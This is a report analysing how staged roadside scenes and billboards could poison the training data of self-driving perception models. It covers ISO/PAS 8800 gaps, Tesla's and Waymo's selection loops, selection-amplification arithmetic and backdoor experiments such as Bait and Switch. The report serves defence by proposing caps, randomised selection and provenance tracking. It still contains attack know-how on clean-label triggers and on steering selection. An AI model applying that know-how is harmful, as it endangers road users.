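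Equivalence classes are a particular problem because they assume that the system treats all the inputs in a class alike, and poisoning is an attempt to make that assumption false. The tester divides possible inputs into classes that should each produce a single response, and tests only a few examples from each to save effort. A flashing light beside a van and a flashing light without one belong in the same class, since the correct response is the same. If the tester happens to choose only examples with the van, or if none of the examples contains a backdoor trigger, the tests miss the fault.

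Independent test data offers the best chance of catching a model's dependence on the van. In Hawkins's method, people outside the development team create the verification dataset, with extra images at the extremes of the listed conditions and in combinations that drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. If these people record crossing lights in other streets, or in the same street months later, most of the lights will flash with no blue van in sight, and a model that depends on the van will miss them. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend separating datasets by place and time, and cite a method that compares image fingerprints to find near-duplicates in the training and test sets. These tests would still miss a backdoor whose trigger the attacker brings to the scene only later.

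Averages can also hide a local fault. In Hawkins's example, the main threshold is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. A failure at one crossing barely changes this score. His robustness test adds haze to images until the model falls below the threshold, and the chosen model meets it up to a haze level of 0.5. This test covers fog, which the developers had listed, but not conditions they had not listed.

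Comparing the new model with the old one is of limited use for detecting an attack. LHP cites a paper by General Motors and Texas A&M University in which identical models, trained on slightly different small batches of the same dataset, produced drastically different results. Engineers reviewing an update therefore expect many small changes in behaviour, and a change caused by an attacker will look like the others.

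One listed measure, the saliency map, addresses the problem more directly by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. If the map for a crossing light highlights the van, an engineer can see that something is wrong even though the answer is correct. ISO's August 2024 draft included "Verifying feature selection" and "Attention or saliency maps" among the headings of an annex on development measures, but the annex is informative, so a maker may leave such maps out. Even if a maker uses them, somebody would have to look at the maps for this class of image.

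A person usually makes the final decision to release an update. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld note that many automotive companies automate software testing but keep a manual approval before release. The approver will see test results and an assurance argument, but is unlikely to see the street where the data was recorded.

### Poisoning, adversarial data and the origin of recordings

The public parts of ISO/PAS 8800, including the contents list, foreword and introduction, do not mention data poisoning or adversarial data. The August 2024 draft has a fuller contents list, but none of its headings refer to security or the origin of data. A table of related publications in the introduction lists ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083 and two general documents on AI, but not ISO/SAE 21434, the standard on vehicle cybersecurity. The clauses and bibliography are available only to buyers and may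 mention any of these subjects or the cybersecurity standard.

Writers on ISO/PAS 8800 treat it as a safety document. In *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) discuss it under AI safety standards and training-data poisoning under security risks. Two of the three work on safety and cybersecurity at the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, so they know both fields. They list poisoning as a possible attack on object detection in automated driving, and say the standards on AI and cybersecurity are at an early stage.

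Abbaspour and colleagues likewise leave the security of datasets to future research. They name adversarial attacks, unauthorised modification and breaches of privacy as threats, and propose access control, encryption, secure transmission and threat modelling. Most of these protect data after the maker has it. Encryption would protect the van recording on its way to the data centre, but the recorded scene would be unchanged. Only threat modelling, which systematically lists who might attack and how, could include a person who arranges scenes beside the road.

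The draft European standard prEN 18282 covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Its scope refers explicitly to data poisoning, which it describes as attacks that try to manipulate the training dataset, and to measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control these attacks. Wooderson and colleagues leave open whether AI in vehicles will come under such general frameworks or under additions to the existing vehicle approval process.

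Safety and security staff could divide the work under ISO/PAS 8800 as they do under ISO 21448, but nobody examines the recordings individually or in groups after the dataset checks. If the people who run those checks look only for accidental gaps, the security staff need their own access to the data and their own grounds for suspicion.

### Models that select and label recordings

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 has two limits that affect the software between the car and the training set. The document covers AI elements in the vehicle and their interactions with external AI elements that can affect safety directly or indirectly, for example through field monitoring, which ISO lists as an indirect effect. It does not cover the development of those external elements, which can follow safety guidance from their own domain, with ISO/PAS 8800 as a possible reference where none exists. The document also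 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods.

Makers use many such tools. In the pipeline that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, software finds suitable recordings by combining map data with a model that matches images to text descriptions. Labelling models then mark objects, lanes, traffic lights and signs, and another model checks the labels for errors. One study they cite found that a newer segmentation model, which outlines objects in images, reduced manual labelling effort by up to 33 to 36% and was nearly as accurate as manual work. Some of the professionals whom Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed also thought AI could help with labelling, but they insisted on keeping a person involved.

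It is not obvious how ISO/PAS 8800 applies to a model in a data centre that picks recordings for training. The model could count as an AI element outside the vehicle with an indirect effect on safety. The maker then has to consider how the model interacts with the car, but may develop it under other guidance or, where there is none, use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference. The model could also count as a software tool, in which case Clause 15 applies.

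Clause 15 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and software tools, including tools that support the AI safety lifecycle. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld place the clause among those with binding requirements, so a maker must justify its trust in these tools in some way. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 excludes only guidelines specific to tools that use AI, so a model that selects recordings may get the same treatment as a compiler.

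That treatment could resemble the one in ISO 26262, although the public text does not show how closely Clause 15 follows it. ISO 26262 has engineers ask whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to catch one, and how likely someone is to notice. These questions suit a labelling model, which can introduce errors that people are slow to find, so the maker should check its output or test the model thoroughly. Either step would help against a staged scene that causes the model to give a false label.

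The blue van attack does not depend on any malfunction. The selection model detected a crossing light, as intended, and the labelling model or the labeller marked it correctly, so a test of these tools would find no fault. To catch the attack, a selection tool would need an additional check, such as limiting how many recordings may come from one place in a given period or sending clusters of similar scenes to a person. The public scope does not require such a check, but a maker could add one.

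### The revision

ISO now lists ISO/PAS 8800 as a document to be revised. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a type of document that ISO can produce quickly for a fast-moving field. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld say such specifications often precede full standards. They suggest that industry has been slow to adopt ISO/PAS 8800 because no law requires it and it is still maturing. Among the twelve professionals they interviewed and the six more who later evaluated their guidance, some knew the document, but their organisations largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it.

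That leaves room to add a check before companies settle into a routine. The revisers could do this without a chapter on attackers. They could add deliberately staged scenes to the root causes that a dataset safety analysis has to consider, and require a maker to keep the place and time of each field recording so that it can find clusters and remove them later. They could also state whether a model that selects recordings is an external AI element or a tool. ISO 21448 is due for revision as well, so the two documents could agree on who handles a scene that looks staged.

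## How Tesla and Waymo choose which scenes to learn from

ISO/PAS 8800 gives makers wide freedom in choosing which field recordings to train on. Tesla and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, have both publicly described how they choose. Both run the usual loop of recording, selecting, labelling, retraining and redeploying. Nearly all of Tesla's cars belong to customers, who must supervise the software and can take over from it, while Waymo owns its cars, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

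Tesla's and Waymo's cars record more than either company could review, and most of their miles are uneventful, so both companies use software to find the few worth learning from. By early 2026 Tesla's data engine had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, and Tesla was aiming for 10 billion as the threshold for safe driving without supervision. Its robotaxis add little to that total. Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that they had passed 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the figure includes supervised trips. Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October, Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*.

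### Tesla's capture rules and shadow mode

Tesla's most detailed public account of its loop dates from June 2021, when Andrej Karpathy, who then led its AI team, told a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR how Tesla had built a training set for judging distance and speed from cameras alone. Engineers had written 221 capture rules by hand and sent them to customers' cars. Some rules were triggered by disagreement, such as the camera and the radar giving different distances to the same vehicle, and others by unstable output, such as a box around a vehicle that jittered from one frame to the next. A car would also save a short clip if the software estimated that the vehicle ahead was slowing sharply and the driver did not brake.

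Tesla combined these rules with shadow mode, in which a new model runs in the car without controlling it. The car compares the model's output with readings from the other sensors, the driver's actions or the model's own output a moment earlier, and uploads a clip when a rule applies. Engineers retrain the model on these clips and redeploy it. Karpathy's team went through this cycle seven times and ended with about a million ten-second clips, six billion labelled objects and 1.5 petabytes of data.

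Software did most of the labelling on Tesla's servers after the drive, so it could use larger models than a car can run and look ahead in the recording. If spray from a lorry hid a car for two seconds, the software could work out where the car was from the frames before and after. People then checked and corrected the labels.

Shadow mode makes it easier for someone to get a staged scene flagged, because a shadow model can flag a scene that doesn't change how the car drives. Tesla also had rules for things that were merely unusual, such as a canoe on a car's roof.

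The rules have probably changed a great deal since 2021, and so have the labels. In 2024 Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to a network that turns camera video into steering and braking, and trained it on recordings of human driving. In this kind of training, the driver's actions serve as the label. If people swerved around a harmless prop, their swerving would become the label without any labeller seeing the scene.

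### Waymo's outer learning loop

Waymo uses a model called the Critic to flag poor driving in its logs, because its cars have no driver whose corrections could mark a mistake. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the rest of this outer learning loop. Waymo generates better behaviour for each flagged event and uses it to train the Driver, its name for the software that drives. It then tests the new version in a simulator, using the Critic to check that the fault has gone, and deploys it only after confirming the absence of unreasonable risk under its safety framework. An inner loop trains the Driver by trial and error entirely in simulation.

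According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic rates obedience to traffic law, smoothness in turns and the comfort of braking as well as danger, across millions of road miles a week. Feedback from riders and communities also helps choose scenes, which gives outsiders a more direct way to draw attention to a place than staging an event there. Automatic labelling models then categorise the data.

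People are involved at two points. The Critic frees engineers to work on the most complex cases. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies under a set governance structure before a safety-relevant update. Waymo mentions no routine human check of each selected recording, and one seems unlikely at millions of miles a week.

An attacker would face an obstacle here that Tesla's 2021 loop did not pose. Each training example pairs a recording with a new way of driving through it, and the new way is usually better. The attacker would need scenes where the car drove sensibly and the correction is worse. For example, a car might slow for a cardboard figure of a child at the kerb. If the Critic recognises the cardboard and marks the braking as needless, the generated alternative may drive past at full speed. With enough such examples, the next Driver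 might slow less for real children who are standing still. The simulator tests would need to include motionless children to catch this.

Waymo builds the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. It adapts this model to each task, then trains smaller models to imitate the adapted versions. A scene that causes errors in one of the three may therefore cause errors in the others, including the Critic when it verifies the fix. Waymo can also turn a recorded scene into realistic simulations with different weather, times of day or traffic. This would produce many versions of a staged scene, as adding fog and rain does.

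A separate validation layer in the car checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law. This is a good defence against a poisoned Driver that proposes an obviously dangerous path. It helps less if the fault is in the car's perception, because a path past a school-crossing light passes the legal check if the system has misclassified the light as off.

### The school bus recall

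Waymo's 2025 recall over school buses shows how quickly a failure on the road can lead to a change in every car. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that displays visual stop signals, such as flashing red lights. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then drove on while the bus was still loading.

The cause was a conflict between stopping for school buses and staying out of their way. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car.

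| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo broadly deploys the faulty release |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds; field monitoring picks up the event |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected vehicles |
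| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of deployment. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The regulator learned of the problem from media reports, which prompted it to open an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

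Waymo had tested the August release, but it still had a fault that appeared only in one kind of scene. A poisoned model would pose the same difficulty for testing, except that an attacker would choose the scene. Waymo may have fixed the fault without retraining, since its filing describes a change in what the software prioritizes and does not mention new training data.

Violations continued after the fix, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 24, as reported in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One on 12 January had a different cause. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle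 Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator. Five human drivers passed the same bus. If a company used answers like this one as labels, an honest mistake in an unstaged scene would produce a false label.

*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 to check whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

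Waymo also worked with the Austin district to record buses in various light patterns and conditions, according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. So arranging scenes for cars to record is a normal way to fill a gap in the data. The maker knows where those recordings came from, but it doesn't know the origin of a similar scene that someone else arranged on a public street.

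### What selection does to a small number of staged clips

Tesla and Waymo both favour scenes that are rare or that the software handled badly, and a person who stages a scene can make it rare or hard for the software to handle. Staged clips may therefore make up a much larger share of the selected data than of the scenes the cars encountered.

Suppose cars offer N candidate clips, of which a share r is staged. The selection software picks staged clips at a rate a and ordinary ones at a rate b, so a = 0.5 means that it picks half of them. On average it picks r·a·N staged clips and (1 − r)·b·N ordinary ones. N cancels when the first number is divided by the sum of both, which gives the staged share after selection:

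q = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

Neither company publishes these rates, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 200 of 1,000,000 clips are staged (r = 0.02%), and the software picks half of the staged clips (a = 0.5) and 0.99% of the ordinary ones (b = 0.0099). It then picks 100 staged clips and about 9,898 ordinary ones. Staged clips make up about 1% of the selection (q = 100 / 9,998), which is about fifty times their original share.

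Odds make the reason easier to see:

q / (1 − q) = (a / b) · r / (1 − r)

Selection multiplies the odds that a clip is staged by a/b, which is about 50 in the example. If the software picks staged and unstaged clips at the same rate, the odds don't change. If a loop selects in two stages, such as a capture rule in the car and a further choice on the server, each stage multiplies the odds by its own ratio, and the second stage's rates apply only to clips that passed the first.

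A stricter filter protects the training set only if it lowers a as well as b. If the maker cuts b by a factor of ten, to 0.00099, and the staged clips still get through half the time, q rises to about 9%. A filter that selects strange scenes is unlikely to lower a for a scene designed to be strange.

The 100 staged clips are 1% of the new batch. If the maker adds the batch to a million older clips, the staged clips make up about 0.01% of the whole. They could still be a large share of the examples of one rare thing, such as the flashing crossing light. Backdoor experiments can test how large a share an attacker needs.

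### Caps and near-duplicates

A maker can limit how many clips it accepts from one place or one car and discard near-identical clips. The table shows the illustrative numbers with such limits applied, on the assumption that the limits remove no ordinary clips. This is roughly true if ordinary clips come from all over the road network.

| Rule applied after selection | Staged clips left | Ordinary clips left | q |
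|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,898 | 1.0% |
| At most 5 clips per place; all staged clips from one place | 5 | 9,898 | 0.05% |
| At most 5 clips per place; staged clips spread evenly over 100 places | 100 | 9,898 | 1.0% |
| At most 1 clip per car; all staged clips from one car | 1 | 9,898 | 0.01% |
| At most 1 clip per car; every staged clip from a different car | 100 | 9,898 | 1.0% |
| Near-duplicates removed; staged clips form 4 groups | 4 | 9,898 | 0.04% |

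A cap on the number of clips from each place works best against the most likely attacker, who has access to one street and limited patience. To get 100 clips past a cap of five, an attacker needs at least 20 places, with props and time at each. But the cap can also harm safety, because some places produce many difficult clips without any tampering, and a badly designed junction may be what the maker should study. The maker could keep all the clips from such a place for analysis and cap only the number that enter training.

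Limiting the number of clips taken from each car does little against an adversarial scene beside a busy road, because many cars pass it and each supplies a single clip. The limit is useful against someone who repeatedly drives their own car past the scene, so it matters more to Tesla, whose cars belong to the public, than to Waymo.

Removing near-duplicates is less reliable than it looks in the table. The software has to recognise that two clips show the same scene, but cars record a parked van at different distances, in different light and with different traffic around it. If the software compares whole images, it will treat many of these clips as distinct. It will also discard some ordinary clips. If it removes half the ordinary clips and leaves four staged ones, q is 0.08% instead of 0.04%, still far below 1%.

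All these rules are weaker when a maker applies them only within a batch. An attacker can add a few clips to every batch and stay under the cap each time while the total grows, so the maker has to count clips from each place across retraining rounds.

### Can an outsider steer the selection?

The formula takes a as given. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) tested whether an outsider can raise it on purpose. They attacked active learning, in which software uses a model's own uncertainty to decide which new examples people should label. The version they attacked selects images with a small margin between the model's confidence in its top answer and in the next one. A photograph scored 48% for one breed of dog and 45% for another has a margin of three points and goes to a labeller, while one scored 97% and 1% does not.

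The attacker in the study could submit images and see the classifier's answers but had no access to its weights, training code or labellers. In one setting the answers included confidence scores, and in a harder one only the top label. The researchers trained a generator to produce noise patterns that a person would hardly notice but that lowered the classifier's confidence. They added such a pattern to pictures that really showed the class they had chosen, so an honest labeller would give the label required for the attack. After retraining, the pattern worked as a backdoor trigger. The classifier assigned the chosen class to pictures of other things that carried the pattern, usually in a stronger version.

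On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million training photographs, this attack worked more than 90% of the time and did not reduce accuracy on normal pictures. The poisoned pictures made up less than 0.1% of the training images, 778 of about 1.2 million in one case. On two collections of much smaller images, where the attacker saw only labels, the average success rates were 68% and 48%. Adding 256 poisoned pictures in each of two retraining rounds produced a stronger backdoor than adding 512 in one round, which supports counting poisoned pictures across rounds.

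The researchers then tried Amazon's commercial labelling service, attacking a model of their own. They submitted 1,000 images, some of them poisoned, and three paid workers labelled each. Every poisoned image passed the service's default selection rule. The workers gave 98.1% of the poisoned images the label the attack required and labelled 99.1% of the clean images correctly. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate on one of the small collections from over 60% to between 15% and 23%.

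Much of this attack does not apply on a road. The pattern is computed noise, which a roadside attacker cannot add to a recording. Training the generator took up to about 520,000 queries to the victim model, whereas a person beside a road can at most watch how passing cars react. The victim models classified single images, while Tesla's hand-written rules and Waymo's Critic assess driving over time and would not respond to the same pattern. The defender's difficulty does apply, however. The paper points out that filtering out anomalous examples conflicts with the purpose of active learning, which is to find them.

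*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives measured values for a. In its experiment, software chose 1% of a pool of unlabelled images in each of ten rounds. Half a percent of the pool was poisoned with a faint wave pattern as the backdoor trigger, and the poisoned images were labelled correctly. Random selection picked about 9% of the poisoned images over the ten rounds. When the software instead chose the images the model was least certain about, and the attackers had tuned theirs to look uncertain, it picked 89%, nearly all in the first round. By the formula, poisoned images then made up about 45% of the first batch and 4.5% of everything selected over the ten rounds. The backdoor worked 44% of the time, against 16% with random selection, and reached 94% in other settings.

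These attackers had the model's weights. When Zhi and colleagues tuned the images on a different model, the software picked them no more often than by chance, even when the two models performed about equally well. In the formula, a fell to b. Different models make uncertain predictions on different images, so an attacker needs some feedback from the target model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues got this feedback through their queries.

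A roadside attacker can see a car brake or a driver grab the wheel, but not a model's confidence. A maker that selects clips by hard braking or driver takeovers is therefore using a signal that outsiders can observe and learn to provoke. If it selects them by a shadow model's hidden output instead, outsiders can observe much less, and attackers without inside access would have to rely on scenes odd enough to confuse almost any model.

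Automatic labelling raises a related worry. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) manipulated models that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, using poisoned examples amounting to 0.1% of the dataset. He attributes this to unlabelled data getting less review, since people use it to avoid that work. A maker that lets software label most of its clips faces some of the same risk, although having people check samples of the labels reduces it.

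Zhi and colleagues suggest, among other defences, randomising the selection rule or combining several rules, so that an attacker cannot prepare for any one of them. The simplest form is to fill part of each batch at random. If the maker in the worked example did this for half of its 9,998 places, the batch would contain about 51 staged clips instead of 100, and q would fall to 0.5%. However, the maker would pay to label about 5,000 clips of mostly ordinary driving.

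## The Bait and Switch experiment with roadside billboards

The attackers in the experiment by Zhi and colleagues could edit image files, which someone at the roadside cannot do. In 2020 Patel and colleagues at New York University tested an attacker without that access, who shows pictures on electronic billboards beside traffic lights and waits for a car's traffic-light classifier to learn from them. The experiment, Bait and Switch, took place entirely in a simulator, but it is the closest published test of what someone at the roadside could do to a training set.

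### The two towns and the billboards

The researchers drove a simulated car around a town with 24 traffic lights in the CARLA driving simulator, recording camera images at 60 frames per second. They kept images taken within 35 metres of a light, 10,400 for each light colour, and used them to train ResNet18, a widely used image-recognition network with about 11 million weights in their version. They then drove the car around a second town with 37 lights and retrained the network on 12,400 images per colour from that town.

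In the scenario, human experts label the images honestly. In the experiment, the simulator recorded the state of each light, so every label was also correct.

The attacker uses a billboard beside a traffic light and never tampers with the light itself. During the bait stage, the billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. In the switch stage, after the model is retrained, the billboard shows the cat at green, the fish at red and the dog at yellow.

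The network's accuracy fell from 99.57% in the first town to 65.51% in the second. Retraining on clean images raised it to 98.25%, even though the test images had billboards in them. The billboards therefore do not confuse a network that was not trained on them, and the accuracy losses in the other runs come from the training data.

### Accuracy after the switch

The table shows the retrained network's accuracy once the pictures no longer match the lights.

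| Lights with billboards during retraining | Billboards at the same lights | Billboards at other lights | Billboards shifted by a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.89% | – | 35% |

The first three billboards lowered the network's accuracy by 21 percentage points at the lights where they stood. With nine or more, the network was less accurate under attack after retraining than before. A network that relied only on the billboard pictures would get every image wrong after the switch, so even in the bottom row something else still influenced the answer.

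The attacker can also put billboards at some junctions and attack at others. When only a few lights had billboards, the damage was smaller at other lights, perhaps because the network had partly associated the picture with particular streets, but the difference nearly vanished when 18 lights had them. Changing the pictures also made little difference. With other images on the billboards at 18 lights, accuracy fell to 64%.

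Developers often save computation by retraining only the last layers of a network. Patel and colleagues tried this with 18 baited lights:

| Share of weights retrained | Accuracy at baited lights | Accuracy at all lights |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| 42% | 65.7% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Freezing most of the network saved 11 to 15 points, far too little to serve as a defence. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, offer a likely reason. They trained four kinds of network, including ResNet18, on images with a misleading cue, then swapped clean and misled blocks of layers and found that no single block caused the errors. The early layers mostly picked up the misleading cue, while the later layers mostly lost the genuine one. A maker that freezes the early layers would therefore prevent only part of the damage. The pattern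 also varied so much between datasets and networks that they doubt there is a general rule about which layers to protect.

### Why the network learns the picture

Training rewards any cue that predicts the label, and a billboard is easier to see than a lamp 35 metres away. A simplified classifier shows what follows. Suppose there are two colours, y = +1 for green and y = −1 for red, and two cues. The lamp has the value a·y and the billboard b·y, where a and b measure how strongly each cue shows up in the image. The classifier gives them the weights u and v and adds them up:

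score = u·a·y + v·b·y

It answers green if the score is positive. The margin m = y·score measures how clearly the answer is right. Since y² = 1, the margin is

m = u·a + v·b

A standard training method reduces the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is u·a + v·b. Here a and b are the strengths of the lamp and the billboard in the image, and u and v are their weights. Each training step raises u in proportion to a and v in proportion to b, with the same factor 1 / (1 + e^m) in both increases. If both weights start at zero, they keep the ratio a : b, so the lamp and the billboard contribute to the margin in the ratio a² : b². A billboard that shows up three times as strongly as the lamp therefore supplies nine tenths of the margin. When the attacker swaps the pictures, the billboard's part changes sign and the margin becomes u·a − v·b. If b is larger than a, this margin is negative and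 the classifier is wrong every time.

The factor 1 / (1 + e^m) shrinks as the answers improve, so a network learns little from lamps it already reads well and a lot from unfamiliar ones, where a billboard can gain influence. Lights without billboards raise only u. This fits the sharp fall in the first table between 18 and 37 baited lights, because once every light has a billboard, nothing in the new data forces the network to read the lamp. ResNet18 is far more complicated than this classifier and did not start from zero, so the formula explains the direction of the results but not their size.

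Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule of this kind a shortcut because it works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the position and ignored the shape. A classifier whose training images show most cows on grass may likewise learn to detect grass.

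Later work has made the mechanism more precise. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks come to rely early in training on the features that vary most across the raw images. In its test on handwritten digits, 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high ones green, and colour alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation between images. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for a small two-layer network on an artificial task, that an amount of data that is enough to learn the true rule is no longer enough once the data also contains a simple misleading cue.

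Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex rule only when the better fit to the data outweighs the extra complexity. On that account, recordings of lights without billboards help because the shortcut fails on them, but more recordings of the baited lights don't, however many the maker collects.

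### How the safety case for retraining creates the opening

Field monitoring exists to find problems like a classifier that misreads about one image in three in a new town. Under ISO 21448, the unfamiliar lamps are a triggering condition and the classifier's weakness on them is a functional insufficiency. Customers' cars would brake at green lights or prompt their drivers to take over, capture rules would save the recordings, and engineers would have good reason to retrain on them. Patel and colleagues themselves point out that the drop in accuracy motivates the retraining, which gives the attacker a way to influence the model.

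The attacker can use this without seeing inside the model. Anyone can guess that the model will be weakest where the lamps look different from those it trained on, and a company that starts a service in a new city reveals where it will need data.

Refusing to retrain would be a poor response. Clean retraining removed nearly all the errors in the second town. Even the network with three baited lights did better under attack, at 77% to 85%, than the network that had not been retrained did without an attack. But the maker loses control over where the remaining errors happen, because someone with a billboard can choose the junction and the hour, whereas unfamiliar lamps cause errors all over town.

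The attack also weakens one of the better defences against staged clips, a cap on how many the maker accepts from each place. A cap works when ordinary clips come from all over the road network. But a maker that wants recordings of one town's lights has only 37 places to collect them from. If it takes the same number from each, three baited lights supply 8% of the new data, whatever the cap.

### What the experiment leaves open

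#### The missing release test

Patel and colleagues do not report how the poisoned network performs without billboards, or how accurate it is while the pictures still match the lights. An ordinary release test would measure one or the other, depending on where the test recordings came from, so the study does not show whether a maker would have noticed the poisoning before releasing the update.

The test result could depend heavily on where the images come from. If they come from the baited junctions during the bait stage, the billboard pictures predict the light colours as well as they did in training, so the network should score highly, as with any overlap between training and test data. If they come from streets without billboards, the result probably depends on how many lights were baited. With 3 of 37 baited, the network would probably pass because it has learned to read the lamp from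 the other 34. With all 37 baited, it might do badly, and the maker would start looking for the cause. An independent set of recordings, which verification under ISO/PAS 8800 can provide, would therefore catch the most damaging version of the attack but might miss the mild one.

An experiment on a racing game supports this guess. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate a skilled driver from camera images. They added a small red square to the corner of some images in which the driver accelerated, and left the recorded actions correct. When 5% of those images carried the square, or 2.3% of the whole dataset, showing the square made the network accelerate 96% of the time, compared with 31% for a network trained on clean data. Without the square, the poisoned network scored 839 points and the clean one 841.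 The poisoned network's score without the square collapsed only when more than about 70 to 80% of the acceleration images carried it in training.

Timing also mattered. When the attackers could show the square only 100 times per race, doing so at random moments reduced the score from 833 to 795. Showing it when the network assigned high confidence to a different action reduced the score to −4,732. Kalra and colleagues edited the image files so that the square always appeared in the same corner, which would be impossible with a roadside object. Their result is still relevant to the release test because it shows that an outsider can steer a driving network that has a nearly perfect score.

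#### From images to driving

Patel and colleagues tested the poisoned classifier on single images and did not use it to control a car. A car approaching a junction captures the same light in hundreds of frames, and it may also have a map, a record of what the light showed a second earlier and a view of the other traffic.

The paper also does not break the errors down by colour, which matters a good deal because the most dangerous error is to take red for green. In the switch it tested, the billboard at a red light showed the picture the network had learned to associate with yellow, and the billboard at a green light showed the one for red. That would tend to make cars stop at green and treat red as yellow. This arrangement did not push the network directly towards taking red for green, but an attacker could choose one that does.

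The classifier appears to have worked on the whole camera image. Many systems could avoid most of the problem by first locating the lamp and classifying only a small crop around it, which would leave the billboard out. A network that turns complete camera video into steering and braking, as Tesla's has done since 2024, cannot use this defence.

#### Billboards that keep time with the lights

The attack needs electronic billboards that change in time with the traffic light, including its few seconds of yellow, for as long as the maker's cars are collecting data. Patel and colleagues suggest that the attacker could buy advertising space, since billboards often stand near junctions. The purchase would leave a contract and a payment record, and residents would find it hard to overlook a dog that appears at every green light. A labeller might notice it too, but would not be required to report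 it, since the job is to mark the light's colour.

Every mistimed picture also weakens the association, and a simulator produces no mistimed pictures. Its data is also very uniform. If the researchers kept every frame, the 37,200 retraining images amount to little more than ten minutes of recording at 60 frames a second. A real fleet would pass the same lights for weeks, in rain and at night, with lorries in front of the billboards. It would also normally add the new recordings to its old ones, most of which show lights with no billboard, whereas the retraining images in the experiment all came from the second town.

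The smallest dose tested was three lights, or 8% of the images if each light supplied an equal share. In the worked example of selection, staged clips made up about 1% of the new batch, and nobody has tested billboards at that level.

#### Uneven reporting

According to the paper's text, the researchers repeated the experiment three times with billboards at randomly chosen lights, but the plot's caption refers to five experiments. The clean baseline is 98.25% in one part of the paper and 99.28% in another. The plot labels the results for billboards at other lights as accuracy at "all locations", so those figures may include the baited lights. These problems don't cast doubt on the main effect, which is large and grows with the number of billboards, but they do mean that a small difference, such as the one between 64% and 62%, may be noise.

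### Tests since 2020

Bait and Switch appears to have no published replication, in a simulator or on a road. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review of the security and reliability of self-driving systems, found few studies of poisoning attacks on them and no known incidents.

The closest thing to a test with real objects used photographs of faces. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* tested a simple attack as a baseline. The researchers added correctly labelled photographs of one person wearing sunglasses to the training set, then checked whether the network mistook a second person in sunglasses for the first. No file needed editing, so this is much closer to a staged scene than their main method. The attack never worked for four of the five pairs of people, even when the added photographs made up 10% of the first person's images. For the fifth pair,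 it worked 35% of the time at a share of 5%, and 81.5% at 10%. The network had already made that mistake 26% of the time before any photographs were added, possibly because the first person wore similar glasses in the original photographs.

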